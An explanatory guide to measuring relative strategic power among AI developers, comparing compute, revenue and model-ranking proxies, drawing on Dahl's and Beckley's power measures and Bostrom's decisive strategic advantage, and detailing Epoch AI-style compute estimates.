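# How to measure relative power among AI developers

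## What strategic power means for an AI developer

An AI developer is a company or laboratory that trains its own AI models. Its strategic power is its ability to get the outcomes it wants despite resistance from rivals, suppliers or governments. Analysts can't observe that ability directly, so they measure proxies such as computing power ("compute"), revenue, valuation, model capability, staff and share of users. In late 2026, which developer ranks first depends on the proxy used.

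OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a private company that plans to list its shares in 2027. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, makes the Claude models and went public in November 2026. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, does its most advanced AI work in its Meta Superintelligence Labs unit. The rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, which makes Grok and is now called SpaceXAI. The leading Chinese laboratories include Moonshot (the Kimi models), DeepSeek and Z.ai (GLM). They are much smaller businesses. *Leading AI companies*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue.

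Anthropic leads in revenue, while OpenAI leads in users. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026), an opinion piece that names Anthropic and Google as the two contenders. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November (IT之家, *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据*, 2026). It also drew 55.7% of October's web traffic to generative AI sites, compared with 24.2% for Gemini and 11.5% for Claude, in Similarweb data that exclude phone apps (林, *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, 2026).

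Which AI developer ranks first can depend on whether we count the chips a company owns or the chips its AI laboratory uses. Google owns the most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that it holds the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's total. An H100-equivalent, or H100e, converts other chips by their peak speed, so a chip 2.3 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.3. For chips used, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI first with 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.58 million and Anthropic with 1.19 million, but the error ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind could easily be ahead of OpenAI.

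Tests of the models do not settle it either. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models tie on Epoch AI's capability index, and Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, uses this tie to argue that the race is between those two companies. Better data would narrow the error ranges but would not end the argument, because these figures measure different things.

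### Power over someone, to do something

Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, took power to be the chance of realizing one's own will "even against the resistance of others", in the translation that Who Rules America's *Studying Power* gives. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, a paper of 1957, offered the formula that most later work starts from: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would otherwise not do. Dahl also turned it into a number. Take the probability that B does x when A tries to bring x about, and subtract the probability that B does x when A does nothing:

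M = P(B does x | A acts) − P(B does x | A does not act)

If B would have done x anyway, M is zero, however rich or feared A may be.

A developer always has power over a particular party, such as a customer, supplier, rival or ministry, on a particular matter, and may have none over another. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a way to track how AI shifts power among companies, governments, universities and the public. It accepts that power is specific in this way and concludes that a single number for a company's total power over everyone would be futile.

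Most published figures about AI developers measure power as resources (chips, cash, staff, models), while Dahl's formula describes power as outcomes, meaning who got their way. The two measures can give very different results. Meta used about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, more than four fifths of Anthropic's figure, yet Pejic writes that Meta's models lack clout in the market. Outcomes also arrive late and are hard to attribute. When a government drops a rule that a developer opposed, it may have been about to drop the rule anyway. In practice, analysts count resources and then check whether past counts predicted who prevailed, as the political scientist Michael Beckley has done for states.

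Kim and colleagues, drawing mostly on Dahl, divide the relation between A and B into five parts: A's bases (its resources), its means of using them, the scope of B's behavior that A can affect, how much A changes the probability of that behavior, and the costs to each side. To illustrate these parts, suppose a developer tells a software company that it will withhold its newest model unless the company stops building a competing one.

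The developer's bases are the model and the chips that run it. As Kim and colleagues stress, these do nothing on their own. The means is the ability to close an account. The scope is the software company's product plans, and probably not its hiring or its politics. For the degree, suppose the company had a 10% chance of dropping its project anyway and a 70% chance under the threat, so M is 0.6. The cost to the developer is the lost account, plus any business it loses when other customers get worried and divide their orders among several developers. The software company's cost of complying (an abandoned product) and its cost of refusing (a worse model and the work of switching to it) need to be counted separately, because the company will weigh one against the other.

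Most of the developer's power in this case depends on how much a customer would lose by refusing it. Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model a score of 65 on the Intelligence Index, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62. Both list at $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output. A customer cut off from one can therefore buy a similar model at the same price from a competitor eager for the business. If both companies refused to sell, the customer might have to use a model whose weights anyone can download and run. The best of those scored 46 in October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of the index, and its maker had not yet released the weights. A developer's hold over customers depends on how much better its model is than the best substitute they can get, so the same model on the same chips gives its owner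 little power in one market and a great deal in another.

The exercise also works when B is a developer. Google rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it, which may give Google leverage over Anthropic that no ranking of their models could show.

### Four questions and their proxies

People who ask which developer is most powerful usually want to know who can build the best model next, who can earn the most, who can make others comply, or who could become impossible to challenge.

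The closest proxy for a developer's power to build its next model is research compute, the compute left for experiments and training after the developer has served its customers. Training, the experiments that guide it, and inference (running the finished model for customers or the developer's own staff) all draw on the same chips, and a chip serving a customer can't run an experiment at the same time. A developer whose sales grow quickly must therefore buy chips as fast as customer demand takes them up, or its research compute will shrink.

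How developers divide their compute between inference and research can change their ranking. By Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, which would leave around 870,000 H100e of its year-end fleet for research and training. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget that year on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If "most" meant 60%, Anthropic had about 710,000 H100e for these uses, and OpenAI's lead shrinks from 550,000 in total compute to about 160,000 in research and training compute. At 73%, the two would have been level. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact share, so the size of any lead is uncertain.

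Measuring earning power takes more than reported revenue, because what a developer can spend on the next round is what remains after costs, plus what investors will add. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter. Pejic puts that loss at 24 times Anthropic's, but warns that the two companies' accounts differ.

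Measuring a developer's power to make others comply requires measuring how much they depend on it. Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on model APIs, according to a count that Pejic cites, but this gives it power over those businesses only to the extent that they would find it hard to leave. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* rightly focuses on dependence, arguing that an actor can dictate terms when governments and industries rely on compute, models or services that are indispensable. A developer with half the market might therefore be unable to dictate terms, while one with a tenth could do so if its customers included, say, a defense ministry with no other supplier.

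Whether any developer could become unassailable depends less on the size of today's gap than on whether it is widening, and whether the leader's own AI is helping to widen it. One relevant measure is how heavily a developer's researchers use AI agents over time. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month. This usage is an input to research, so it does not show how much faster the research is moving as a result.

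### Reading a figure

Some of the confusion arises because people compare stocks with flows. A stock is an amount at a moment, such as chips on December 31 or cash in the bank. A flow is an amount over a period, such as a quarter's revenue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports a stock of $130 billion on OpenAI's balance sheet and a flow of $45 billion in expected cash burn this year. Together, these figures suggest that OpenAI could keep burning cash at that rate for a little under three years. The date of a stock also matters a great deal in a fast-growing industry. OpenAI's compute grew from 0.6 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, the company had about 1.1 gigawatts on average during the year, so anyone who uses the December figure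 to judge what it could train in 2025 overstates its compute by about 70%.

Run-rate revenue is a flow, calculated by scaling recent revenue, usually a month's, up to a year, so it can be mistaken for a full year's actual revenue. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion is equivalent to $40 billion a year, but its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November and, Forlini reports, about the same two months earlier. Growth during the quarter explains some of the difference. The method of calculation may also explain some of it, since Landymore describes OpenAI's figure as subscription income combined with a projection of how much customers will use its products.

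A net measure of a developer's compute or revenue subtracts the part that goes to other companies or other uses, while a gross measure includes it. Google's 5 million H100e is a gross figure for Google DeepMind, since Google rents many of those chips to other firms and uses others for its own business. Revenue can also be counted either way. When a customer buys $100 of Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic books the full $100 and records the cloud company's cut as an expense. Before 2026, when a customer bought $100 of OpenAI's models through Microsoft, OpenAI booked $20. Epoch AI estimates that sales through cloud companies made up 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue from running models in 2025. If that share still held in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's old method would cut Anthropic's revenue for the quarter from $17 billion to about $14 billion, which would still put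 it ahead of OpenAI, but by much less.

The last distinction is between leading indicators, which move before power shifts, and lagging ones, which move after. Over the past year, total compute would have wrongly predicted whether OpenAI or Anthropic would have more revenue, even though compute might be expected to lead revenue because developers rent chips and train models before they win customers. Epoch AI judges that Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, when Anthropic's revenue run rate was $9 billion. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Anthropic's run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, and OpenAI's was somewhere above $40 billion in August. One case proves little, but it is a reason to backtest a measure, by checking whether its past values predicted what came later, before calling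 it a leading indicator.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The idea of an unassailable developer comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other advantages, big enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. An AI developer with such a lead could prevail over all its rivals combined, including states. That is a severe condition, and Anthropic is far from meeting it. Anthropic has the highest revenue and by one index the best model, but it rents its chips from companies that compete with it and operates under governments that can regulate it. The research organization RAND has modeled a narrower, economic version, in which a lead reinforces itself until followers cannot catch up.

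In Dahl's terms, the holder of a decisive strategic advantage could make every other actor much more likely to do what it wants, on almost any matter and all at once, without sacrificing more than it could bear. Bostrom distinguished having this advantage from using it. Whether the holder would use it depends on its motives and restraint, which counts of chips or revenue don't measure.

Bostrom argues that whether a project gains such an advantage depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Suppose one project is three months ahead of the next. If the transition takes a few weeks, the leader finishes before anyone else has begun. If it takes ten years, several projects go through it together and the three months hardly matter. A capability lag is the number of months a follower needs to reach the level a leader has already shown. The same lag can matter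 a great deal or very little, so anyone who reports one should also report how much the leader improves in that time.

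## Testing whether a measure tracks power

A developer's chip count or revenue is a useful proxy for its power only if developers with more tend to get their way. To test this, an evaluator first states an outcome the measure should predict, such as which of two developers will have the higher revenue in a year. The evaluator then records the values of the measure and its rivals before anyone knows the outcome. The rivals should include a simple one, such as "whichever company has the higher revenue today". Cases where the measures disagree deserve the most attention, because if compute and revenue both favor the same company and it wins, the result gives no reason to prefer either measure.

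Recording the value early guards against later revisions. In 2014, Nigeria's statisticians updated their methods and raised their estimate of the country's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) by 89%. Kitchen (2026) uses this example in *Methods of National Power Analysis* and remarks that no serious scholar would call Nigeria almost twice as powerful, although many formulas for national power would imply it. A developer's revenue can also jump if the company changes how it records sales through a cloud partner.

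Choosing an outcome to test a measure against is hard. Höhn (2011), in *Geopolitics and the Measurement of National Power*, collected 69 formulas for the power of states, with two to 236 variables, and found that 73% used arbitrarily chosen weights. Some designers tested their formulas against opinion. Norman Alcock and Alan Newcombe, two Canadian peace researchers, had 38 Canadians rank 122 countries by power. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a ranking by national product matched the answers at 0.85 and a ranking by military spending at 0.92. Such agreement shows that a measure tracks reputation, but not necessarily power. Polling investors about AI companies would have the same weakness, since investors read the same chip counts and revenue figures as everyone else.

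In *Back to Bipolarity*, Lind (2024) used a better benchmark, an agreed list of the great powers between 1820 and 1990. She asked which metrics distinguish those countries from the rest and how high a country must score to count as a great power. Michael Beckley went further and tested metrics against which countries won their conflicts.

### Beckley's wars and disputes

Beckley's *The Power of Nations* (2018) covers wars and lesser disputes involving great powers from 1816 to 2010. He compared three measures of power by checking, for each measure, whether the stronger side in each conflict prevailed.

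GDP is the simplest measure. The second is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, which scholars of war have used since the 1970s. It averages a country's share of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A country with a tenth of the world's total in every category scores 0.1. Both are gross measures, so a large, poor country can do well on them. Its population counts directly in two of CINC's six categories.

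Beckley's own proposed measure is GDP multiplied by GDP per person, which the economic historian Paul Bairoch had suggested. It is meant to approximate net resources, or what a country has left after paying to keep itself running. Suppose two countries each produce $1,000 a year, one with 100 people and the other with ten. If it costs $5 a year to keep a person alive, the first country has $500 to spare and the second has $950. Their GDPs are equal, but Beckley's formula scores them at 10,000 and 100,000. That is the right order, but the gap is ten to one when the real gap is about two to one. If keeping a person alive costs $9, the surpluses are $100 and $910, and the ratio between the scores is close to the real one. The formula is therefore safer for ranking countries than for measuring how far apart they are. GDP also enters the formula twice, so Nigeria's revision would have multiplied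 its score by about 3.6.

| Measure | Stronger side won, 54 wars | Stronger side won, 276 lesser disputes |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% (about 37) | 64% (about 177) |
| CINC | 70% (about 38) | 64% (about 177) |
| GDP × GDP per person | 78% (about 42) | 70% (about 193) |

All three measures predict the winner better than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. The evidence that the third is better than the other two is weaker than the percentages suggest, because ten percentage points of 54 wars is about five wars. How strong that evidence is depends on how often the measures disagreed. If GDP and Beckley's measure predicted different winners in only five wars, and his was right each time, a coin would do as well about 3% of the time. If they disagreed in 15 wars and his was right in ten, a coin would do as well 15% of the time, which is weak evidence.

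The 276 lesser disputes add evidence, because the result points the same way and a difference of six percentage points is about 17 cases. But the same countries appear repeatedly, so the disputes are not independent trials. Beckley also put his measure into statistical studies that leading journals had published over the previous five years, and it improved the fit in most of them. Together, these results make it likely that net measures do better than gross ones by a modest margin.

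The individual cases where the measures differ are more persuasive than the totals because they suggest a reason for the difference. China had a far larger economy than Britain when the First Opium War began in 1839, but it lost the war. Most of its output went to feeding several hundred million people, which left little for a modern navy. Beckley divides such costs into production, welfare and security. The Soviet Union is his most instructive example of all three.

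### The Soviet Union on paper

Ray Cline, a former senior CIA analyst, published the best-known power formula in 1975. He added up points for population and territory, economic capability and military capability, then multiplied the total by the sum of two coefficients, for strategic purpose and national will. The Soviet Union scored 67.5, nearly twice the United States' 35.0, but it dissolved 16 years later.

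Part of that result came from Cline's opinions. As Höhn explains, Cline set the scores for purpose and will himself, without data. He marked the United States down because he saw the Vietnam War as a humiliation caused by poor strategy and weak resolve. Material strength could earn at most 50 points in the 1975 edition, so the Soviet Union needed a multiplier of at least 1.35 to reach 67.5. If the United States had close to full marks for material strength, its multiplier was about 0.7, and nearly all of the gap between the superpowers came from Cline's judgment of their purpose and will.

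The scores also changed too fast to be measuring anything stable. The Soviet lead shrank to 523 against 421 in the 1977 edition, then grew to 458 against 304 in the 1980 edition. Iran scored 128 in 1977, more than China, France or Britain, but 16 in 1980, after its 1979 revolution.

Still, the Soviet Union looked formidable even without Cline's coefficients. It passed the United States in the early 1970s on CINC, which includes no judgments of will. Beckley notes that it also led in scientists, research spending and weapons. These leads were real, unlike the "missile gap" that worried Americans around 1960, but maintaining them drained the country's resources.

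Production costs are the resources an economy uses up in making things. Soviet planners rewarded factories for volume, and the factories used far more steel and energy than Western ones to make comparable goods. CINC counts steel and energy as strength, so this waste raised the Soviet score. Similarly, the Soviet Union employed a great many scientists, but their inventions were slow to reach ordinary factories. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that much of a technology's value comes from this kind of spread, or diffusion.

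The Soviet Union's welfare costs came from feeding, housing and caring for a population larger than America's on a much smaller income. About a fifth of Soviet workers were still on farms in the 1970s, yet the government still bought American grain. Security costs are what a state spends to hold its position before it can try to improve it. Soviet forces had to garrison Eastern Europe and guard a long border with a hostile China, while a large secret police watched the country's own citizens. A tank division in Siberia added to every count of Soviet weapons, but it was not available for a contest with the United States.

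Net measurement can overcorrect, however. Lind puts Soviet GDP at about 44% of the American level at its peak. With roughly 1.2 times as many people, the Soviet Union then had about 37% of America's income per person, so Beckley's formula would make it about a sixth as powerful as the United States. Yet it kept up a military rivalry for decades that absorbed much of America's diplomatic and military effort. Lind finds that great powers often competed hard with only a quarter or a third of the leading state's GDP. Although the formula predicts the eventual winner well, it is a poor guide to how much trouble the loser could cause along the way. Someone who wants to know whether a trailing AI developer can still constrain the leader should test measures against cases of such constraint, and should expect the threshold for it to lie well below parity.

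### Objections to the test

Critics of resource counts point out that resolve and luck also decide wars. Höhn describes Steven Rosen's attempt to account for resolve by multiplying a country's strength by its tolerance for losses. In Vietnam the communist side lost around 800,000 men out of a population of just over 20 million, or about 4%. The United States lost fewer than 50,000 out of more than 200 million, or about 0.025%. The difference surely helps to explain the result, but nobody could have known these figures in 1964. Beckley accepts that resolve and luck matter, but argues that if one way of counting resources picks winners more often than another across two centuries, it is the better way to count. Kitchen's analysis offers him some support. Power is a probability of prevailing, so the American defeat doesn't mean that the United States was weaker than North Vietnam, and even a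 good measure should be expected to pick the wrong winner in some wars.

A harder problem is that wars are not a random sample of conflicts. Weak states back down when they expect to lose, and when they do fight, they often have some advantage that the measure misses. Beckley replies that the comparison between measures is fair because all of them are tested on the same wars. This is only partly convincing. If leaders look at the size of an enemy's economy and army before deciding to fight, the wars that those numbers would have predicted best may never happen. In the wars that remain, the familiar numbers were close or misleading, so a less familiar measure will look better than it deserves to. The same could happen with AI developers. If a start-up sees a rival's chip count and decides not to build a competing model, an analyst has no contest to score, even though the chips have given the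 rival the kind of power that Dahl described.

Others object to using income per person as a stand-in for efficiency. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, responding to earlier work of Beckley's, argued that low incomes can make armed forces cheaper to develop and build. It also argued that China's middle class, at about 250 million people, was already close in size to the whole American population, and that the 750 million poorer people probably did little to reduce China's military capability. The point about averages is a good one, because a government that can tax its rich regions and neglect its poor ones has more to spend than the average implies. Beckley concedes that the measure is crude, but argues that richer countries generally get more out of each worker and soldier, and that direct estimates of countries' net wealth go back only a few decades, too short a time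 to test against many wars. An analyst who can subtract the actual costs should do that instead of using income per person.

Kitchen would reject any single score, arguing that there is no common unit for adding ships to diplomats and that few resources convert easily from one use to another. But he allows that adding up resources works best for economic, financial and technological questions, where money can often serve as the unit. Most of the questions people ask about AI developers are of these kinds.

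### From countries to companies

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to production costs is what it spends to serve customers: the chips that run the model, the electricity and the cloud companies' cut of sales. The equivalent of welfare costs is the payments it owes whether or not revenue arrives, such as data center rent, minimum payments under chip contracts and interest on debt. Security costs are what the developer spends to defend itself against rivals and regulators. They include lawyers, protection against theft of its models, raises to stop competitors from hiring its staff, and price cuts made only to keep customers from leaving.

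The revenue left after paying to serve customers can go toward better models or new markets. This surplus differs from profit because accountants also subtract research spending, which the surplus can fund. Suppose two developers each take in $10 billion and lose $5 billion. One spends $3 billion on serving customers and $12 billion on research, while the other spends $12 billion on serving customers and $3 billion on research. Before research, the first has $7 billion left and the second is $2 billion short. An analyst can't tell from a reported loss alone which of the two a developer resembles more.

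Commitments are easy to count twice. A contract to rent chips next year is an obligation, but also a claim on compute that rivals may be unable to get. An analyst should either count the chips among the developer's resources and subtract the rent from its cash, or leave out both. Defensive spending is the hardest of the three to isolate, since the same lobbyists may be opposing one rule and promoting another that would hurt a competitor.

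The analogy is imperfect in three ways. Serving customers uses compute, but it also brings in revenue and can make customers dependent on the developer, whereas wasted Soviet steel brought the state nothing. A company can also shed obligations by dropping free users, laying off staff or selling a division, while a government has to keep feeding its people. Finally, outside money matters far more to developers. The Soviet Union lived mainly on what it produced, but a developer can grow stronger while running a deficit for years, as long as investors keep funding it.

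Beckley's formula multiplies GDP by GDP per capita. The equivalent for companies, revenue multiplied by revenue per employee, would be a poor measure of an AI developer's power. Population is a reasonable guide to a country's running costs because every citizen has to eat. But a developer's largest costs come from chips, so a company with few staff could score very well while spending all its revenue on computing.

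Wars also usually have a winner and a loser, while two AI developers can both double their sales in the same year. Before scoring a contest, the analyst therefore has to decide whether to compare developers by rank, by the size of the gap between them, or by their distance from the best model in the world. Kitchen recommends deciding this separately for each kind of competition. There is also far less history to test against. Beckley had 54 cases from two centuries of great-power wars, barely enough to tell three measures apart. Any backtest on AI developers has only about half a dozen companies and a few years of data, so even a measure that fits perfectly may do so by luck.

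## Estimating who has how much computing power

Compute is the easiest of an AI developer's resources to count because it consists of physical chips, installed in buildings with large power supplies. But analysts get very different totals depending on whether they count chips when they are made, sold or installed, and the company that owns a chip is often not the one using it.

### Which chips to count

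Counts of chip ownership assign each chip to the company that bought it. By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none. These counts help show which companies could cut off others' access to compute, but not which companies can train the next model.

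A count of the chips a developer uses includes all those available to it for research, training and inference, whoever owns them. A count of contracted chips adds those it has ordered, many of which don't exist yet. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts Anthropic's chip contracts at $800 billion. The company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, so at that rate the contracts would cover about 45 years of compute spending.

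To judge what a developer can do on a given date, an analyst should count the operating chips it uses, meaning chips that are installed, powered and ready for work.

Estimates also depend on how they count the chips that run a developer's models in someone else's cloud. Epoch AI includes the chips on which cloud companies run Claude, because Anthropic pays for them, and leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't pay for them. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic would widen if Microsoft's chips were included, which could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, or if the cloud companies' chips were excluded, which would lower Anthropic's by about 10%.

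### Where the evidence comes from

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over several years. It reported the figures in units of electrical power.

The main figure for Anthropic comes from its competitor OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with 1.9 for OpenAI. OpenAI had a motive to understate Anthropic's number, since it was promoting its compute lead to investors, as the newsletter writer taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Epoch AI checked the number against an Amazon campus in Indiana built for Anthropic and against Anthropic's reported spending. The campus held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, which fits a total of more than a million H100e. The spending fits less well, because Anthropic paid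 42% as much as OpenAI for cloud computing in 2025 but supposedly had about three quarters as much power by December. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them.

SpaceX has stated in securities filings how many chips it has in Colossus 1 and 2, its data centers near Memphis, and satellite images help establish when each phase began running. For Google and Meta, analysts start with the revenue that chip suppliers such as Nvidia and Broadcom report, convert it into a number of chips, and divide those chips among the buyers.

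This method works poorly for Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world's AI compute. That is about a million H100e, less than Anthropic alone uses. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which may have exceeded 100,000 in 2024, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also doesn't divide the total among companies, so it gives no figure for DeepSeek or Moonshot to compare with OpenAI's.

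### From gigawatts to H100e

Converting OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into chips depends on whether the figure covers only computing equipment or also the data center's cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI gives 90% odds that OpenAI meant the equipment alone. If OpenAI meant the whole building, the figure would have to be divided by 1.1 to 1.7 to get the equipment's share. The central estimate, which allows for this uncertainty and for errors in OpenAI's own number, is 1,950 megawatts of equipment.

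The next step is power per chip. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but about 1,450 once we add its share of the server and the network. Nvidia's newer GB200 takes about 2,090 watts and has 2.53 times the H100's peak speed. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips and keeps them for years, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched what Nvidia was selling. By the end of 2025 that gives about three chips of the H100's generation for every two newer ones. For five such chips:

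Power: 3 × 1,453 + 2 × 2,090 ≈ 8,540 watts

Compute: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2.53 ≈ 8.06 H100e

Compute per megawatt: 8.06 ÷ 0.00854 ≈ 944 H100e

At that density, 1,950 megawatts would hold 1.84 million H100e. The full model also includes OpenAI's older, less efficient A100 chips, which lower the average to about 890 H100e per megawatt and the total to 1.74 million.

The estimate depends more on what OpenAI meant by "power" than on any detail of the chips. If it meant power for the whole building, its fleet was only a little over 1 million H100e. Spending offers a separate check. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100e by December at the prices of the time. That is close to the power-based estimate, but the two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000 for the end of 2024, so some of the agreement in 2025 may be luck.

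H100e is also a better unit for training than for serving customers. It measures a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, but a chip that runs an AI agent spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Two developers with equal H100e may therefore be able to serve very different numbers of customers if one has newer chips.

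### Ranking five developers

In September 2026, Epoch AI published these estimates of the compute that five developers were using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | What its power figure covers |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | How Google divides its chips |
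| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A competitor's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | How Meta divides its chips |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | When new chips began running |

Epoch AI (2026) produced the intervals by running each model many times with different plausible inputs and discarding the lowest and highest 5% of the results. Its methodology page now puts SpaceXAI at 635,000, allowing for some chance that part of a new cluster was already running.

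The estimates are too uncertain to rank OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's median is 160,000 higher, but DeepMind's interval is 1.5 million wide. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and roughly symmetrical in percentage terms, there is an almost 40% chance that DeepMind had more compute.

The order of two companies can be clear even when their intervals overlap. Anthropic's interval overlaps OpenAI's, yet Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind. Epoch AI explains that errors in its figures for chip owners can be correlated, so a mistake that raises one company's figure also raises another's. The power figures for OpenAI and Anthropic both come from OpenAI, and both conversions rely on similar assumptions about chips. The main doubt about DeepMind's figure is unrelated to OpenAI, so there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel when those two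 are compared.

Google's ownership of about a quarter of the world's AI compute does little to resolve that doubt. Of the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned, Epoch AI estimates that 69%, or 3.42 million, were running at the end of the year. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models took 35% of the cloud half, mainly to serve businesses that use Gemini, and 57% of the other half:

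DeepMind's share: 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

DeepMind's compute: 3.42 million × 46% ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 61% for the first guess, and from 40% to 81% for the second. The chips that DeepMind doesn't use serve cloud customers or Google products such as advertising, search and maps. Google could move some of them to DeepMind, but it would have to give up profitable business. Google's total holdings therefore indicate how much computing power DeepMind might get in an emergency, not how much it has now.

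Similarly, Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, more than OpenAI rented, but its AI laboratory shares them with the systems that pick posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram.

### Subtracting what customers use

OpenAI had about 870,000 H100e of research compute, the net measure, at the end of 2025. DeepMind may well have had more. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion that year on a category that is mostly shared AI research, close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. Google also pays much less for its chips, because it designs them itself and doesn't pay a cloud company's margin. Epoch AI tentatively infers from this that DeepMind had around a million H100e for research.

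The best evidence for Anthropic is now its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing. Downing reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third, or under $3 billion, on serving customers.

Subtracting all inference from a developer's total compute would underestimate its research compute, because research uses inference too. Developers run inference for their own coding agents, for tests of new models, and for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a great many tasks and learns from its scores. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals after an outside audit. In the paper's illustration, a developer uses 19% of its compute to serve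 customers, 4% to check for misuse, 64% for research that makes its models more capable, and 4% for other research, and leaves 7% idle. Subtracting only the customers' share would give an estimate of 81% for research, when the true figure is 68%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute.

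A lead in research compute probably gives a smaller lead in research progress. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) models the rate of software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes work by AI. Under this formula, doubling research compute with no extra labor makes progress 37% faster. If OpenAI had 870,000 H100e for research and Anthropic had 710,000, OpenAI's 23% advantage in chips would make its progress only about 10% faster, other things being equal. The exponents are assumptions, but some discount seems right because chips are of little use without good ideas to test.

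Tadepalli's main argument makes research compute look more important. The evaluation group METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half once we account for the research compute that Anthropic would have added to keep up with its faster researchers.

### A share of a growing total

A developer's share of the world's compute indicates how much is left for everyone else. Chip suppliers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but how many were running depends on how long installation takes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers two cases. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, the running total at the end of December equals everything sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e, and OpenAI's 1.74 million is 11% of that. If the delay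 is two quarters, the total falls to 12 million and OpenAI's share rises to 15%.

OpenAI's own figure hardly changes, because it comes from power that was already in use. Dividing it by all the chips ever sold gives less than 9%. Both delays are plausible. In early 2025, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months, then cut it to weeks. But overheating held up many of Nvidia's new GB200 systems for months during the same period.

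Under either assumption, the five developers in the table probably used less than half of the world's running AI compute. That leaves the leaders room to expand faster than the chip industry for a while. Suppose two developers together have 20% of the total and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's total triples. Their compute then grows a third faster than the world's, and after t years their share is:

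Share = 20% × (4/3)^t

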